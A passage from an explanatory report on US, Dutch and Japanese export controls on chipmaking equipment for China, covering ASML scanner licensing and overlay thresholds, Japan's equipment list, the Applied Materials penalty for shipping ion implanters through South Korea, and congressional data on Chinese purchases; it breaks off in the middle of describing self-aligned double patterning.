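Foreign companies own some of the advanced fabs in China. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. Without special treatment for these fabs, the October 2022 rule could have stopped American companies from supplying them and hurt allies whose support Washington wanted.

BIS decided to consider license applications for such fabs case by case, and soon gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorizations. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said at CSIS that the next step would probably be a cap on how advanced their Chinese production could become.

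Samsung and SK Hynix received standing authorizations as "validated end users" in October 2023, and TSMC later got one for its Nanjing fab. These let the three companies import approved American equipment without a new license for each shipment. In 2025 the US government withdrew this status from all three, effective December 31. BIS said it intended to license what the South Korean companies needed to run their existing fabs, but not what they needed to expand those fabs or upgrade their technology.

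Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC then received annual approvals for 2026. Their suppliers can continue to ship, but Washington can now tighten the terms at each annual renewal. This makes long-term investment in these fabs riskier, since companies plan production lines years ahead.

### Why an international agreement could not do the job

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international body for controlling sensitive goods, took over Cold War controls in 1996 and covers chipmaking equipment. But it has more than 40 members, including Russia, and as IAPS notes, it can add new controls only by consensus. Russia can therefore block any proposal, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has had little reason to help the United States restrict China.

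Wassenaar would be poorly suited to restricting these sales even if Russia were not a member. Its members agree on which goods to control, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale, so a new entry on the list would not have obliged the Netherlands to refuse a scanner to SMIC. The Arrangement also has no equivalent of the US rule that allows a machine into one Chinese fab but keeps it out of another. Washington therefore negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and each wrote controls under its own laws.

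## Which ASML scanners can China buy?

Dutch rules matter more than American ones for ASML's scanners, because a machine shipped from the Netherlands generally needs no US license. The Dutch government blocks sales of EUV scanners and the most advanced immersion scanners to all Chinese buyers. It allows some sales of older immersion models, depending on the buyer, and requires no license for dry DUV scanners, which have air instead of water between the lens and the wafer.

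The table gives the position in 2026.

| Scanner | Main use | License needed for China | Can China get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV (EXE models) | Finest layers of the newest chips | Dutch | No |
| EUV (NXE models) | Critical layers of leading-edge chips | Dutch; the government has blocked sales since 2019 | No |
| Immersion, NXT:2000i and later | Most demanding DUV layers | Dutch, since September 2023 | No; ASML has expected no licenses since January 2024 |
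| Immersion, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Mid-critical layers of advanced and older chips | US for some advanced fabs from late 2023; Dutch since September 2024 | Often, if the fab makes older chips |
| Immersion, NXT:1965i | Multi-patterning for chips below 20 nanometers | Apparently none | ASML planned to start shipping by the end of 2026 |
| Dry DUV, such as the NXT:1470 | Less demanding layers | None for the machine itself | Yes |

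So far, China has lost much less from the ban on High-NA than from the ban on standard EUV, because High-NA has only just entered commercial production. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) describes Intel using it for some layers of one processor line.

Dry scanners are useful even to advanced fabs, because many layers of an advanced chip have larger features. ASML lists the TWINSCAN NXT:1470 at more than 300 wafers an hour, with overlay better than 4.5 nanometers on actual products. A Chinese fab can buy this scanner without a Dutch license, but an American ASML employee would still need a US license to help a fab that makes advanced chips.

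### Why the rules use overlay

Regulators could not have used resolution to separate one immersion scanner from another. Many Chinese fabs can buy ASML's NXT:1980Fi but not its NXT:2000i, and both have a resolution of 38 nanometers, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*. Speed would also have been a poor test, because the 1980Fi processes 330 wafers an hour while the more tightly controlled NXT:2100i processes 295, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

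The newer machines are better mainly at overlay, partly because they have better alignment sensors. Overlay matters most when a fab uses multi-patterning. Suppose a fab wants lines 18 nanometers wide, separated by 18-nanometer gaps. An immersion scanner can't print them all at once, so it might print every other line, then print the lines in between with a second exposure. If the second exposure lands 2 nanometers too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 20 and 16 nanometers. With an error of 4 nanometers, they alternate between 22 and 14, and neighboring lines are more likely to touch.

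A fab that prints all the lines in one EUV exposure avoids this error, though it still has to align the layer with the one below. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7-nanometer chip needs up to 34 patterning steps with immersion alone, compared with nine with EUV. A small improvement in overlay therefore helps a Chinese fab without EUV more than it helps TSMC.

The US and Dutch rules use a measure called dedicated chuck overlay, which is the alignment error between two patterns printed by the same scanner with the wafer on the same chuck, or stage. The error is larger when two different scanners print the patterns, and larger still on actual products. For the NXT:2100i, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* gives 0.9 nanometers on one machine and 1.3 nanometers between machines.

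The rules first apply a resolution test of 45 nanometers, which excludes dry scanners. Without water, the numerical aperture can't exceed 1, so even at the physical limit for k1, a dry scanner using 193-nanometer light can't print a half-pitch below 0.25 × 193 / 1, or about 48 nanometers. Overlay then divides the immersion scanners into three groups:

- **1.50 nanometers or less:** The NXT:2000i and later models are in this group. They need a license for any buyer in China.
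- **More than 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometers:** This group contains the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The US rule restricted them only for fabs that make advanced chips, and the Netherlands later required a license for them too.
- **More than 2.40 nanometers:** Neither government's scanner controls cover these machines.

The 1.50-nanometer threshold roughly separates scanners suited to 7-nanometer chips from those suited to 5-nanometer ones. According to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*, the NXT:1980D was accurate enough for 7-nanometer production. For 5-nanometer chips, ASML was working to an overlay error of 2.4 nanometers on finished wafers, of which the scanner could contribute no more than 1.9, and the NXT:2000i met that requirement. Because the 2.4 nanometers is measured on finished wafers, it isn't comparable with the legal limit of 2.40.

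A chipmaker can still attempt 5-nanometer chips with a less accurate scanner, but more of the chips are likely to fail. The threshold therefore makes advanced chips more expensive to produce, but not impossible.

The NXT:1980i only just avoids the stricter group. The legal test uses a machine's maximum overlay error, which ASML specifies as 1.6 nanometers for one version, the 1980Di, just above the 1.50 threshold. At that version's launch, ASML (2015) reported a demonstrated dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2 nanometers, well below the threshold. The 0.1-nanometer margin in the specification is less than the width of a silicon atom, so a modest upgrade could give a fab the performance of a machine it isn't allowed to buy. This helps explain why BIS restricts upgrades as well as machines.

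### The NXT:1965i

The 2.40-nanometer limit creates a different problem, because a supplier can sell a less accurate scanner that the rules don't cover. In April 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, accused ASML of doing this with the NXT:1965i, an older model it had stopped selling. The committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) summarizes his letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and cites reports that ASML planned to start shipments to China by the end of the year.

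Moolenaar asked Rubio to press the Dutch government to treat the 1965i at least as strictly as the more capable 1980i. Under the present thresholds, the Netherlands could refuse to license the sale of a 1980i to a fab, while ASML could sell the same fab a 1965i without a license. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* describes a version of this scanner as suitable for double and multiple patterning in chips below 20 nanometers, so it is useful for more than old designs.

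Moolenaar also said that the shipments would "materially accelerate" Chinese production of AI chips. Whether they would depends on how many machines ASML ships and how much yield a fab loses to their poorer overlay. An advanced fab could also use these machines for its less critical immersion layers and keep its better scanners for the critical ones.

### How the Dutch controls grew

The Dutch government began by blocking EUV sales in 2019. XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* reports that ASML has never had permission to ship these machines to Chinese customers.

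The restrictions next extended to immersion scanners. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington and reportedly reached an informal understanding to restrict some chipmaking machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the understanding covered lithography tools above certain performance thresholds, but the governments never published the details.

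The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the controls in a letter to parliament on March 8, 2023. Her decree of June 23 required a license to export advanced chipmaking equipment that wasn't already on the European Union's common control list (Mayer Brown, 2023). The government published it in the official gazette on June 30. Schreinemacher said she acted on national security grounds (Silicon Semiconductor, *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*, 2023).

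The decree took effect on September 1, 2023. It covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, and some equipment from another Dutch toolmaker, ASM International. It did not name China, but Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* reported that the industry expected the government to refuse Chinese applications.

ASML could still ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i to China during 2023 under a license from the Dutch government. Late that year the government revoked part of the license, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). In January 2024 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told investors not to expect any licenses that year for shipping the NXT:2000i or later models to China.

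By then, the United States had restricted two scanners that the Netherlands had not. A rule that BIS published in October 2023 restricted exports of the Dutch-built NXT:1970i and 1980i to certain advanced Chinese fabs. For nearly a year, ASML had to apply to the US government to ship them to those fabs.

The Dutch government took over licensing of both models in September 2024 by adding them to its own export rules. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) says that ASML would now apply to the Dutch government for export licenses instead of the US government. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says that the measure is not a ban. The government decides case by case, and the requirement applies to all exports outside the European Union. The full text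 is in the Government Gazette (Staatscourant 2024, number 29008).

The next expansion took effect on April 1, 2025. The Dutch government said in *Klever* (2025), named after the then trade minister, that the expansion covered a "very limited number" of technologies and goods. It gave certain measuring and inspection machines as an example and mentioned no additional scanners. Such machines matter for multi-patterning because a fab has to measure overlay errors to correct them. In April 2026, Bits&Chips reported that the Netherlands still allowed ASML to service and repair equipment in China.

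### How the buyer decides the fate of an NXT:1980i

ASML launched the NXT:1980Di in 2015, and it became a standard machine in Chinese fabs making both advanced and older chips. When BIS changed its rules in October 2023, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, told investors that the new restrictions could cover the 1980Di only if a customer used it to make advanced chips, according to the South China Morning Post.

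Whether a Chinese fab can buy ASML's NXT:1980i can depend on which chips it makes. Under the October 2023 rule, the American restriction applied to an order from a fab making 7-nanometer AI processors, but not to one from a fab making 28-nanometer chips for cars. Since September 2024 both orders have needed a Dutch license, and the Dutch government can approve the car-chip fab's order and refuse the other.

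In January 2024 Dassen expected that only "a handful" of Chinese fabs would be unable to get licenses for the 1970i and 1980i, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and the American Enterprise Institute attributes about 70% of these sales, or roughly 90 machines, to Chinese customers. The institute estimates that most of those 90 were from the 1980Fi series.

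The Netherlands began requiring licenses for the best immersion scanners in September 2023, and the US rule published that October restricted sales of the next-best ones to some advanced fabs. The American Enterprise Institute argues that slow Dutch action gave Chinese companies two years to build up stocks before the rules tightened, but the main gap, which still exists, is narrower. A buyer that says it makes older chips can get a machine that also works well for advanced ones.

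Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a US House committee that the Netherlands allows exports of the 1980i to certain Chinese companies for making older chips, and that once in China the machines go into storage or to more advanced production lines. His testimony doesn't establish how many machines are diverted this way. Some buyers do make older chips, and China has many fabs for them. But a scanner can work for decades, so a license decision based on what a fab makes this year can't ensure that the machine keeps being used for older chips.

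Governments could reduce the risk of diversion in two ways. They could check more closely where the machines end up, which is difficult without access to Chinese fabs. Or they could ban sales to all of China, as the proposed MATCH Act would require for immersion scanners. A countrywide ban would make it much harder to divert newly sold machines, but it would also stop sales to fabs that make ordinary chips.

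Under current rules, China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML forecast about 20% for the full year, which implied a larger share in the second half.

### Can China buy from Nikon or Canon instead?

Chinese fabs can't get EUV scanners from Nikon or Canon, because neither company makes them. Nikon does make immersion scanners, but Japan has required export licenses for machines like ASML's NXT:1980i since July 23, 2023, more than a year before the Netherlands did.

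Japan could in principle approve a scanner that the Netherlands would refuse, or the other way round, because each government decides its own cases.

Canon's scanners use wavelengths of 248 nanometers or more, without immersion. Even with an aperture of 1 and the lowest possible k1, 248-nanometer light could only print a half-pitch of about 62 nanometers. That is coarser than the 45-nanometer resolution test, so the immersion controls don't cover these machines. They compete with ASML's older dry scanners but can't replace the machines that China can't get.

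Nikon could give China only limited help because its market share is small. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90%. Even so, Washington has reason to keep Japan's rules in line with the Dutch ones, since any large difference would send orders to the more permissive country. Fortune (2024) reported that the US government asked Japan in March 2024 to widen its equipment controls.

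### Did an EUV scanner reach China?

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told senior ASML executives that an EUV scanner might be operating in China. If true, this would be the most serious known breach of the lithography controls. ASML denied it, saying it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China," nor any part "specially designed" for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

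ASML also argued that nobody could have moved an EUV scanner to China unnoticed. Each scanner is about the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds few of them. It is therefore very unlikely that a customer's complete scanner could disappear and then run in China without ASML's knowledge.

They are weaker evidence about parts, which are easier to move and might help Chinese engineers trying to build their own EUV machine. Unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, which the company also denied. ASML's statement covers parts specially designed for EUV machines. It doesn't rule out shipments of ordinary parts that could be used in several kinds of scanner, and it can't account for everything other companies might have sold.

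The officials refused to show Bloomberg their evidence, saying it was sensitive, and the Commerce Department didn't answer questions about whether it had proof. Gore-Langton notes that US officials had raised similar suspicions before without producing evidence. By June 24, Liu (2026) was describing the claim in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* as a rumor that had met with ridicule. As of December 5, 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that an ASML EUV scanner is in China.

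## Which tools from Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and their rivals can China buy?

Chinese fabs can still buy ordinary versions of most process tools from abroad. The US and Japanese governments restrict the versions that suit advanced chips, which they define by technical details such as how narrow a hole an etcher can cut. Whether the sale of an ordinary machine needs a license can depend on the seller's nationality. Applied Materials or Lam Research may need one to sell a Chinese fab an etcher even when Tokyo Electron needs none to sell a similar machine.

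### What the restricted machines do

The table gives examples from Japan's export control list. Most of the thresholds are in *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), the Japanese trade ministry's guide to additions that took effect on May 28, 2025. The wet-etching and resist entries date from 2023. For these, the table follows *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023), an English summary of the draft rules written for a law firm.

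| Process | Example of a machine on Japan's list | Main suppliers of this kind of machine |
|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy (growing crystal layers) | Grows silicon or silicon-germanium at 685°C or less, with a chamber that cleans the wafer first | Applied Materials, ASM International |
| Wet etching | Removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Dry etching of deep holes | Cuts holes under 40 nanometers wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
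| Atomic layer deposition | Deposits molybdenum or ruthenium under certain conditions | ASM International, Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Resist coating and developing | Processes resist for EUV | Tokyo Electron |
| Cleaning | Dries single wafers with supercritical carbon dioxide or by sublimation | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Defect inspection | Finds defects of 21 nanometers or less, using certain light or electron-beam sources | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech |
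| Overlay measurement | Measures to within 0.5 nanometers and has certain features for speed or integration | KLA, ASML |

Chipmakers use epitaxy, etching and atomic layer deposition to build the newest transistors, in which current flows through stacked sheets of silicon. An epitaxy machine first grows alternating crystal layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. It has to do this at a fairly low temperature because heat makes germanium drift into the silicon. An etcher then removes the silicon-germanium, leaving gaps between the silicon sheets.

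The etcher has to remove silicon-germanium while barely touching the silicon. If it must etch 20 nanometers sideways into the silicon-germanium, and etches it 100 times as fast as silicon, the silicon exposed longest loses 0.2 nanometers from each face. If it etches only 10 times as fast, that silicon loses 2 nanometers from each face, or 4 in all, from a sheet that may be only about 5 nanometers thick.

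Atomic layer deposition then coats the sheets on all sides. The machine sends in one gas after another, and each reacts only with the exposed surface, so a uniform film builds up even inside a narrow gap. The same method can deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, which are attractive for very narrow wires because copper and tungsten usually need a lining that takes up part of the width. Selective deposition grows a film on one material but not on the material beside it. It can fill a hole with metal from the bottom up without leaving a void.

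Memory chips depend more on deep holes. In NAND, the etcher drills through more than a hundred layers at once to make a column of memory cells. In DRAM, each cell stores its charge in a tall, thin capacitor. If a hole 90 nanometers wide and 30 times as deep (2.7 micrometers) tilted by half a degree, its bottom would move about 24 nanometers sideways, more than a quarter of its width. Japan's 2023 list covered etchers for holes under 100 nanometers wide that also met other conditions. The 2025 entry in the table has fewer conditions but applies only to narrower holes.

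Tall, thin structures are also hard to clean. As rinse water dries between them, its surface tension pulls them together, and they can bend, stick or break. Drying with supercritical carbon dioxide, which is under so much pressure that it is neither quite a liquid nor a gas, avoids this because it has no surface tension. Sublimation also avoids the problem, by turning a solid directly into a gas.

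Japan's restriction on resist coaters matters less to Chinese fabs because it covers only coaters for EUV, which are of little use without an EUV scanner. Tokyo Electron can still sell these fabs coaters for immersion scanners without a Japanese license. If a Chinese company builds a working EUV scanner, however, it will also need an EUV coater and resist.

### Japan's list

METI published a draft of its first large expansion on March 31, 2023, two months after the understanding with Washington and The Hague, and put it into force on July 23. The expansion added 23 categories of chipmaking equipment and materials to the 10 already on the list. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* (2023) lists 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for inspection and annealing (heat treatment).

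The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the controls covered more equipment than expected and that about 10 Japanese companies would need licenses. But at least five of the 23 categories concern only EUV, including the thin membranes that protect EUV reticles and the machines that make them. Those five did little to limit what a fab without an EUV scanner could produce.

Japan's export controls apply to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) points out, although the press widely described them as aimed at China. A Japanese company therefore can't avoid applying for a license by sending a machine to a third country first.

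Exporters can use a simplified process for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Exports to China need individual approval from METI, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Nakagawa and colleagues describe a possible shortcut in the draft that would let an exporter seek a bulk license for repeated sales to a Chinese customer with which it has a continuing relationship.

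In January 2025, a month after BIS's largest expansion of its equipment controls, METI proposed a second round. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) notes that the proposal tightened restrictions on testing and measuring equipment and went into more technical detail than the earlier rules. The proposal covered machines that find defects on wafers or measure overlay, whereas the only inspection category added in 2023 was for EUV masks.

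METI also extended some license requirements to less capable tools. One entry had covered dry etchers with gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated or cooled zones. Fast valves let the etcher alternate quickly between gases, and the zones keep the etching even across the wafer. Since May 2025 the entry has covered etchers with valves that switch in under 500 milliseconds and at least 10 zones.

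METI removed a condition from the entry for epitaxy machines about keeping the wafer in a vacuum or inert gas between steps, so a supplier can no longer avoid the control by leaving out that feature. METI loosened one deposition entry, for a type of carbon film, by raising the minimum thickness from 100 nanometers to 2 micrometers and replacing a limit on stress with one on density. It also created a separate entry for machines that deposit dense carbon films.

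Besides complete machines, the 2025 additions cover equipment for upgrading an immersion scanner if the upgrade brings overlay to 2.4 nanometers or less, meets the resolution test and raises throughput by at least 1%. They also cover software for designing multi-patterned chips and for adjusting the patterns on DUV reticles. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) announced another revision of the controls on critical and emerging technologies, effective February 14, 2026, so exporters have to check these thresholds against the current text.

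### Where the US and Japanese rules differ

Japan is stricter than the United States on some listed machines. The deep-hole etcher in the table needs a Japanese license for any buyer in China, but an American company can sell the same kind of machine without a license to an unlisted Chinese fab that makes only older chips.

The two lists overlap considerably because both governments have tried to identify the machines that matter most for advanced chips. Morgan Lewis counts 24 types of equipment and three types of software in BIS's December 2024 additions. The new controls span eight new legal codes and seven revised ones for equipment and related software and technology, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

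The larger difference concerns machines on neither government's list of advanced equipment. BIS can still require a license for these because of the buyer or the chips it makes, while Japan relies mainly on the machine's specifications. A Japanese company can therefore sell an advanced Chinese fab most of the many general-purpose machines it uses without applying to METI.

Japan has a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that might help a buyer make weapons, which METI widened on October 9, 2025. *Japan to expand export controls on dual-use technologies from October 9* (Hsiao, 2025) reports that the expansion covers machine tools, integrated circuits, drones, radar, and navigation and testing equipment. The rule identifies goods by customs code, and exporters whose goods fall outside the specified codes don't have to check the buyer or the use under the new rule, according to an official answer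 published by CISTEC (2025), a Japanese center that advises companies on export controls. Even for goods with those codes, the Japanese rule depends on whether they might contribute to weapons, while the US rule depends on whether a fab makes advanced chips.

### A SMIC fab orders an ordinary etcher

Suppose that on December 5, 2026, a SMIC subsidiary that makes 28-nanometer chips wants to buy a dry etcher too basic for the U.S. or Japanese list of advanced equipment. Applied Materials and Lam would ship from the United States, and Tokyo Electron would ship from Japan.

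| The SMIC fab | Applied Materials or Lam | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| On the Entity List, makes older chips | Needs a US license | Needs no license |
| Not on the Entity List, makes older chips | Needs no license while the affiliates rule is suspended | Needs no license |
| Makes advanced chips, listed or not | Needs a US license, which BIS would presumably deny | Needs no license |

The Tokyo Electron column covers sales in which Japan's catch-all rule doesn't apply, Huawei has no part, and controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of the etcher's value, the usual limit for foreign goods.

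An American company that built the etcher abroad and shipped it from Singapore, for example, would still need a US license if BIS had marked the SMIC subsidiary with Footnote 5. That label extends US law to many foreign-made machines.

A license requirement doesn't always mean a refusal. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes SMIC's Entity List restrictions as a ban on items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometers and below. An ordinary etcher for a 28-nanometer fab would not fit that description, so BIS might approve it. But the American seller has to wait for a decision, while Tokyo Electron can ship as soon as the machine is ready.

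### Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea

Applied Materials faced this kind of delay in 2020, and its response led to the second-largest penalty BIS has ever imposed. The equipment was ion implanters, general-purpose models that Applied had been shipping to SMIC without a license. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines of various kinds from Applied for about $1.4 billion, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

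BIS told Applied by letter on September 25, 2020, that it needed a license to send SMIC certain items, including implanters. On December 18, BIS put SMIC and several subsidiaries on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to US export law.

Applied had been preparing for such restrictions since the spring. It built its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and planned to move part of the work for SMIC's orders to a subsidiary in South Korea. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the plan. After SMIC ordered a machine, workers in Gloucester partly built it and sent it to South Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish it. Workers there completed and tested most of the modules and shipped them to China. Applied still shipped other customers' implanters from Gloucester.

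Applied's trade specialists believed that enough work in South Korea would "substantially transform" the implanters into foreign products. Applied then wouldn't need a license unless another US rule for foreign goods applied. But substantial transformation is a customs-law test that the export regulations don't use. BIS concluded that the implanters were still American because production had begun in the United States and almost all the parts came from there. The 25% limit on American content didn't apply because it covers only foreign-made goods.

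Applied sent SMIC 54 implanters this way between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two other shipments. BIS valued the equipment at $126,250,150. On February 12, BIS (2026) announced a settlement in which Applied admitted to 56 violations and agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice that value. BIS described the penalty as the legal maximum. It equals about 1% of Applied's revenue in its 2022 financial year.

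BIS also imposed a three-year ban on Applied's exports but suspended it. The ban can take effect if Applied fails to pay the fine on time or to complete two audits of its trade with China, covering 2026 and 2027. This threat is probably more serious than the fine, because Applied earned about 90% of its revenue outside the United States. According to BIS, the managers and compliance staff responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied.

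Applied said settling was in the interest of the company and its shareholders and that it remained committed to complying with trade rules, Supply Chain Dive reported.

### The American complaint and the Japanese position

American toolmakers complain that strict US rules cost them sales to foreign rivals while China still gets the equipment. Applied's internal messages show that it held this view years before the settlement. In January 2021 a manager wrote that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door" with offers of immediate delivery. Applied feared losing $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. Applied also believed that foreign competitors could quickly make most of what it sold to SMIC.

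The same messages suggest that switching would not have been easy for SMIC. It urged Applied to hurry because a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its fabs. SMIC was still waiting when the first machine left South Korea in March 2021, almost six months after BIS's letter. It would have had little reason to wait if an equally good foreign implanter had been available immediately.

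Sales figures don't show that American companies lost the Chinese market either. CSIS found that the combined Chinese revenue of Applied, Lam and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Tokyo Electron and the Japanese testing company Advantest also did better in China than elsewhere. Chinese buyers stockpiled machines during much of this period, which may have masked some lost American sales. The figures also don't show how much more the American companies would have sold under equal rules.

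According to CSIS's sources, Japan agreed in the January 2023 understanding not to replace the American machines that US rules had taken off the Chinese market. That promise makes most sense for the advanced types that only American companies made. It gives Applied and Lam less protection for ordinary etchers, which Tokyo Electron already makes.

The Japanese government presents its controls as a security measure against the military use of advanced chips. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, said the 2023 additions would supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement and took account of other countries' rules, according to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). On this view, Japan was making its own decision about dangerous technology and did not need to copy every American restriction.

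CISTEC's *貨物等省令一部改正による 半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), submitted to METI as comments on the draft, praised Japan for listing specific machines instead of adopting an American-style rule based on what a fab produces. A list is easier for exporters to follow because they can check a machine's specifications themselves but may not know which chips a customer makes. CISTEC also approved of METI's focus on machines that are hard to replace. Tokyo Electron also has a commercial reason to prefer this approach, since China is a major market for it.

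A list of controlled machines is easier to follow, but advanced Chinese fabs can still buy machines that aren't on Japan's list and use them to make advanced chips. The proposed MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to bring their rules closer to the American ones.

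## What do Chinese fabs make with the foreign machines they have?

SMIC uses foreign immersion scanners and process tools to make phone processors and AI chips about as dense as those from TSMC's older 6-nanometer process. CXMT uses similar equipment to make modern DRAM and has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought most of these machines legally, many of them while the rules were tightening.

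### Buying before and between the rules

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, is the most detailed public account of these purchases. The committee spent 11 months collecting sales data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80% to 85% of the world market. The data cover the companies' 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. The committee took the companies' figures as accurate, did not look for illegal sales, and accused no company of making any.

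Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' machines and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Their share of the companies' revenue rose from about 25% to 39%.

China's share of the scanners ASML sold, counted in machines, rose even faster.

| Type of ASML scanner | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All scanners | 29% | 44% | 59% |

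Chinese buyers changed their orders as each rule took effect. Orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero after the Dutch government restricted those machines, while orders for the less accurate NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

China was also building many fabs for ordinary chips, so not all of these purchases were stockpiling. Sales data don't show what a buyer later makes with a machine.

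### Who the buyers were

The committee called a Chinese company "restricted" if it or a known affiliate was on any of three US lists. Only the Entity List restricts exports. The other two concern investment and links to the Chinese military. Five restricted companies, including SMIC and YMTC, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers.

In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted at the time, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, more than three times the two toolmakers' combined sales to restricted buyers in 2022.

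The committee concluded that US rules put American companies at a disadvantage. That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from Tokyo Electron's sales, because the company competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam. ASML's sales are weaker evidence, because no American company makes a competing scanner.

American suppliers also received many licenses. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thought the approved items were very probably not for advanced chips.

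All five toolmakers cooperated, and the committee says it considered their comments on its findings. Their public response was limited. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025), Lam did not answer questions about whether it would change its China strategy. The committee quoted older remarks by the chief executives of ASML and KLA that chipmakers would build fabs elsewhere if they didn't build them in China. It took this as evidence that the toolmakers could do without the Chinese market.

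The committee made nine recommendations. The broadest was a countrywide control on every machine that can process standard 300-millimeter wafers, which would affect far more than advanced chips. It also wanted to:

- bring Dutch and Japanese rules into line with American ones, using the foreign direct product rule if the two governments refused;
- stop all allied sales to restricted companies;
- cover listed companies' affiliates automatically and track where machines go;
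- control important components of chipmaking machines;
- keep Chinese machines out of fabs that use American or allied ones.

The remaining recommendations were more money and authority for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, and support for American and allied toolmakers.

### Why the same owner can keep buying

The committee objected mainly to rules that apply to one fab or company at a time. The US restriction on the NXT:1980i, for example, covered SMIC's 7-nanometer lines but not its fabs for older chips. A SMIC subsidiary in Beijing was a top customer of all five toolmakers, and four of them also had other SMIC businesses among their top customers.

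Similarly, the committee counted CXMT as restricted but not CXJD, a company with the same ultimate owner. All five toolmakers sold to CXJD.

A company that owns both a restricted and an unrestricted fab benefits even if every machine stays in the fab it was bought for, because the company can move older products to the unrestricted fab and use the restricted fab's scanners only for advanced chips. Diverting permitted machines to advanced production adds to the problem, but no public source has measured by how much.

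New companies can also buy freely until Washington lists them. Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million in 2024. Its sales to companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee said Lam may have redirected sales from the first group to the second, which would have been legal.

The suspended affiliates rule would close only part of this gap, because it would not cover a sister company whose parent is not on the list.

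### How an immersion scanner prints a 7-nanometer layer

With a resolution of 38 nanometers, ASML's best immersion scanners can print lines at a pitch of 76 nanometers in one exposure. The densest layers of a 7-nanometer chip need about half that pitch or less. A fab can get there with self-aligned double patterning:

1. The scanner prints lines at twice the final pitch, and an etcher cuts the pattern into a temporary layer, leaving a row of ridges.
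2. A deposition machine coats the ridges evenly with a thin film.
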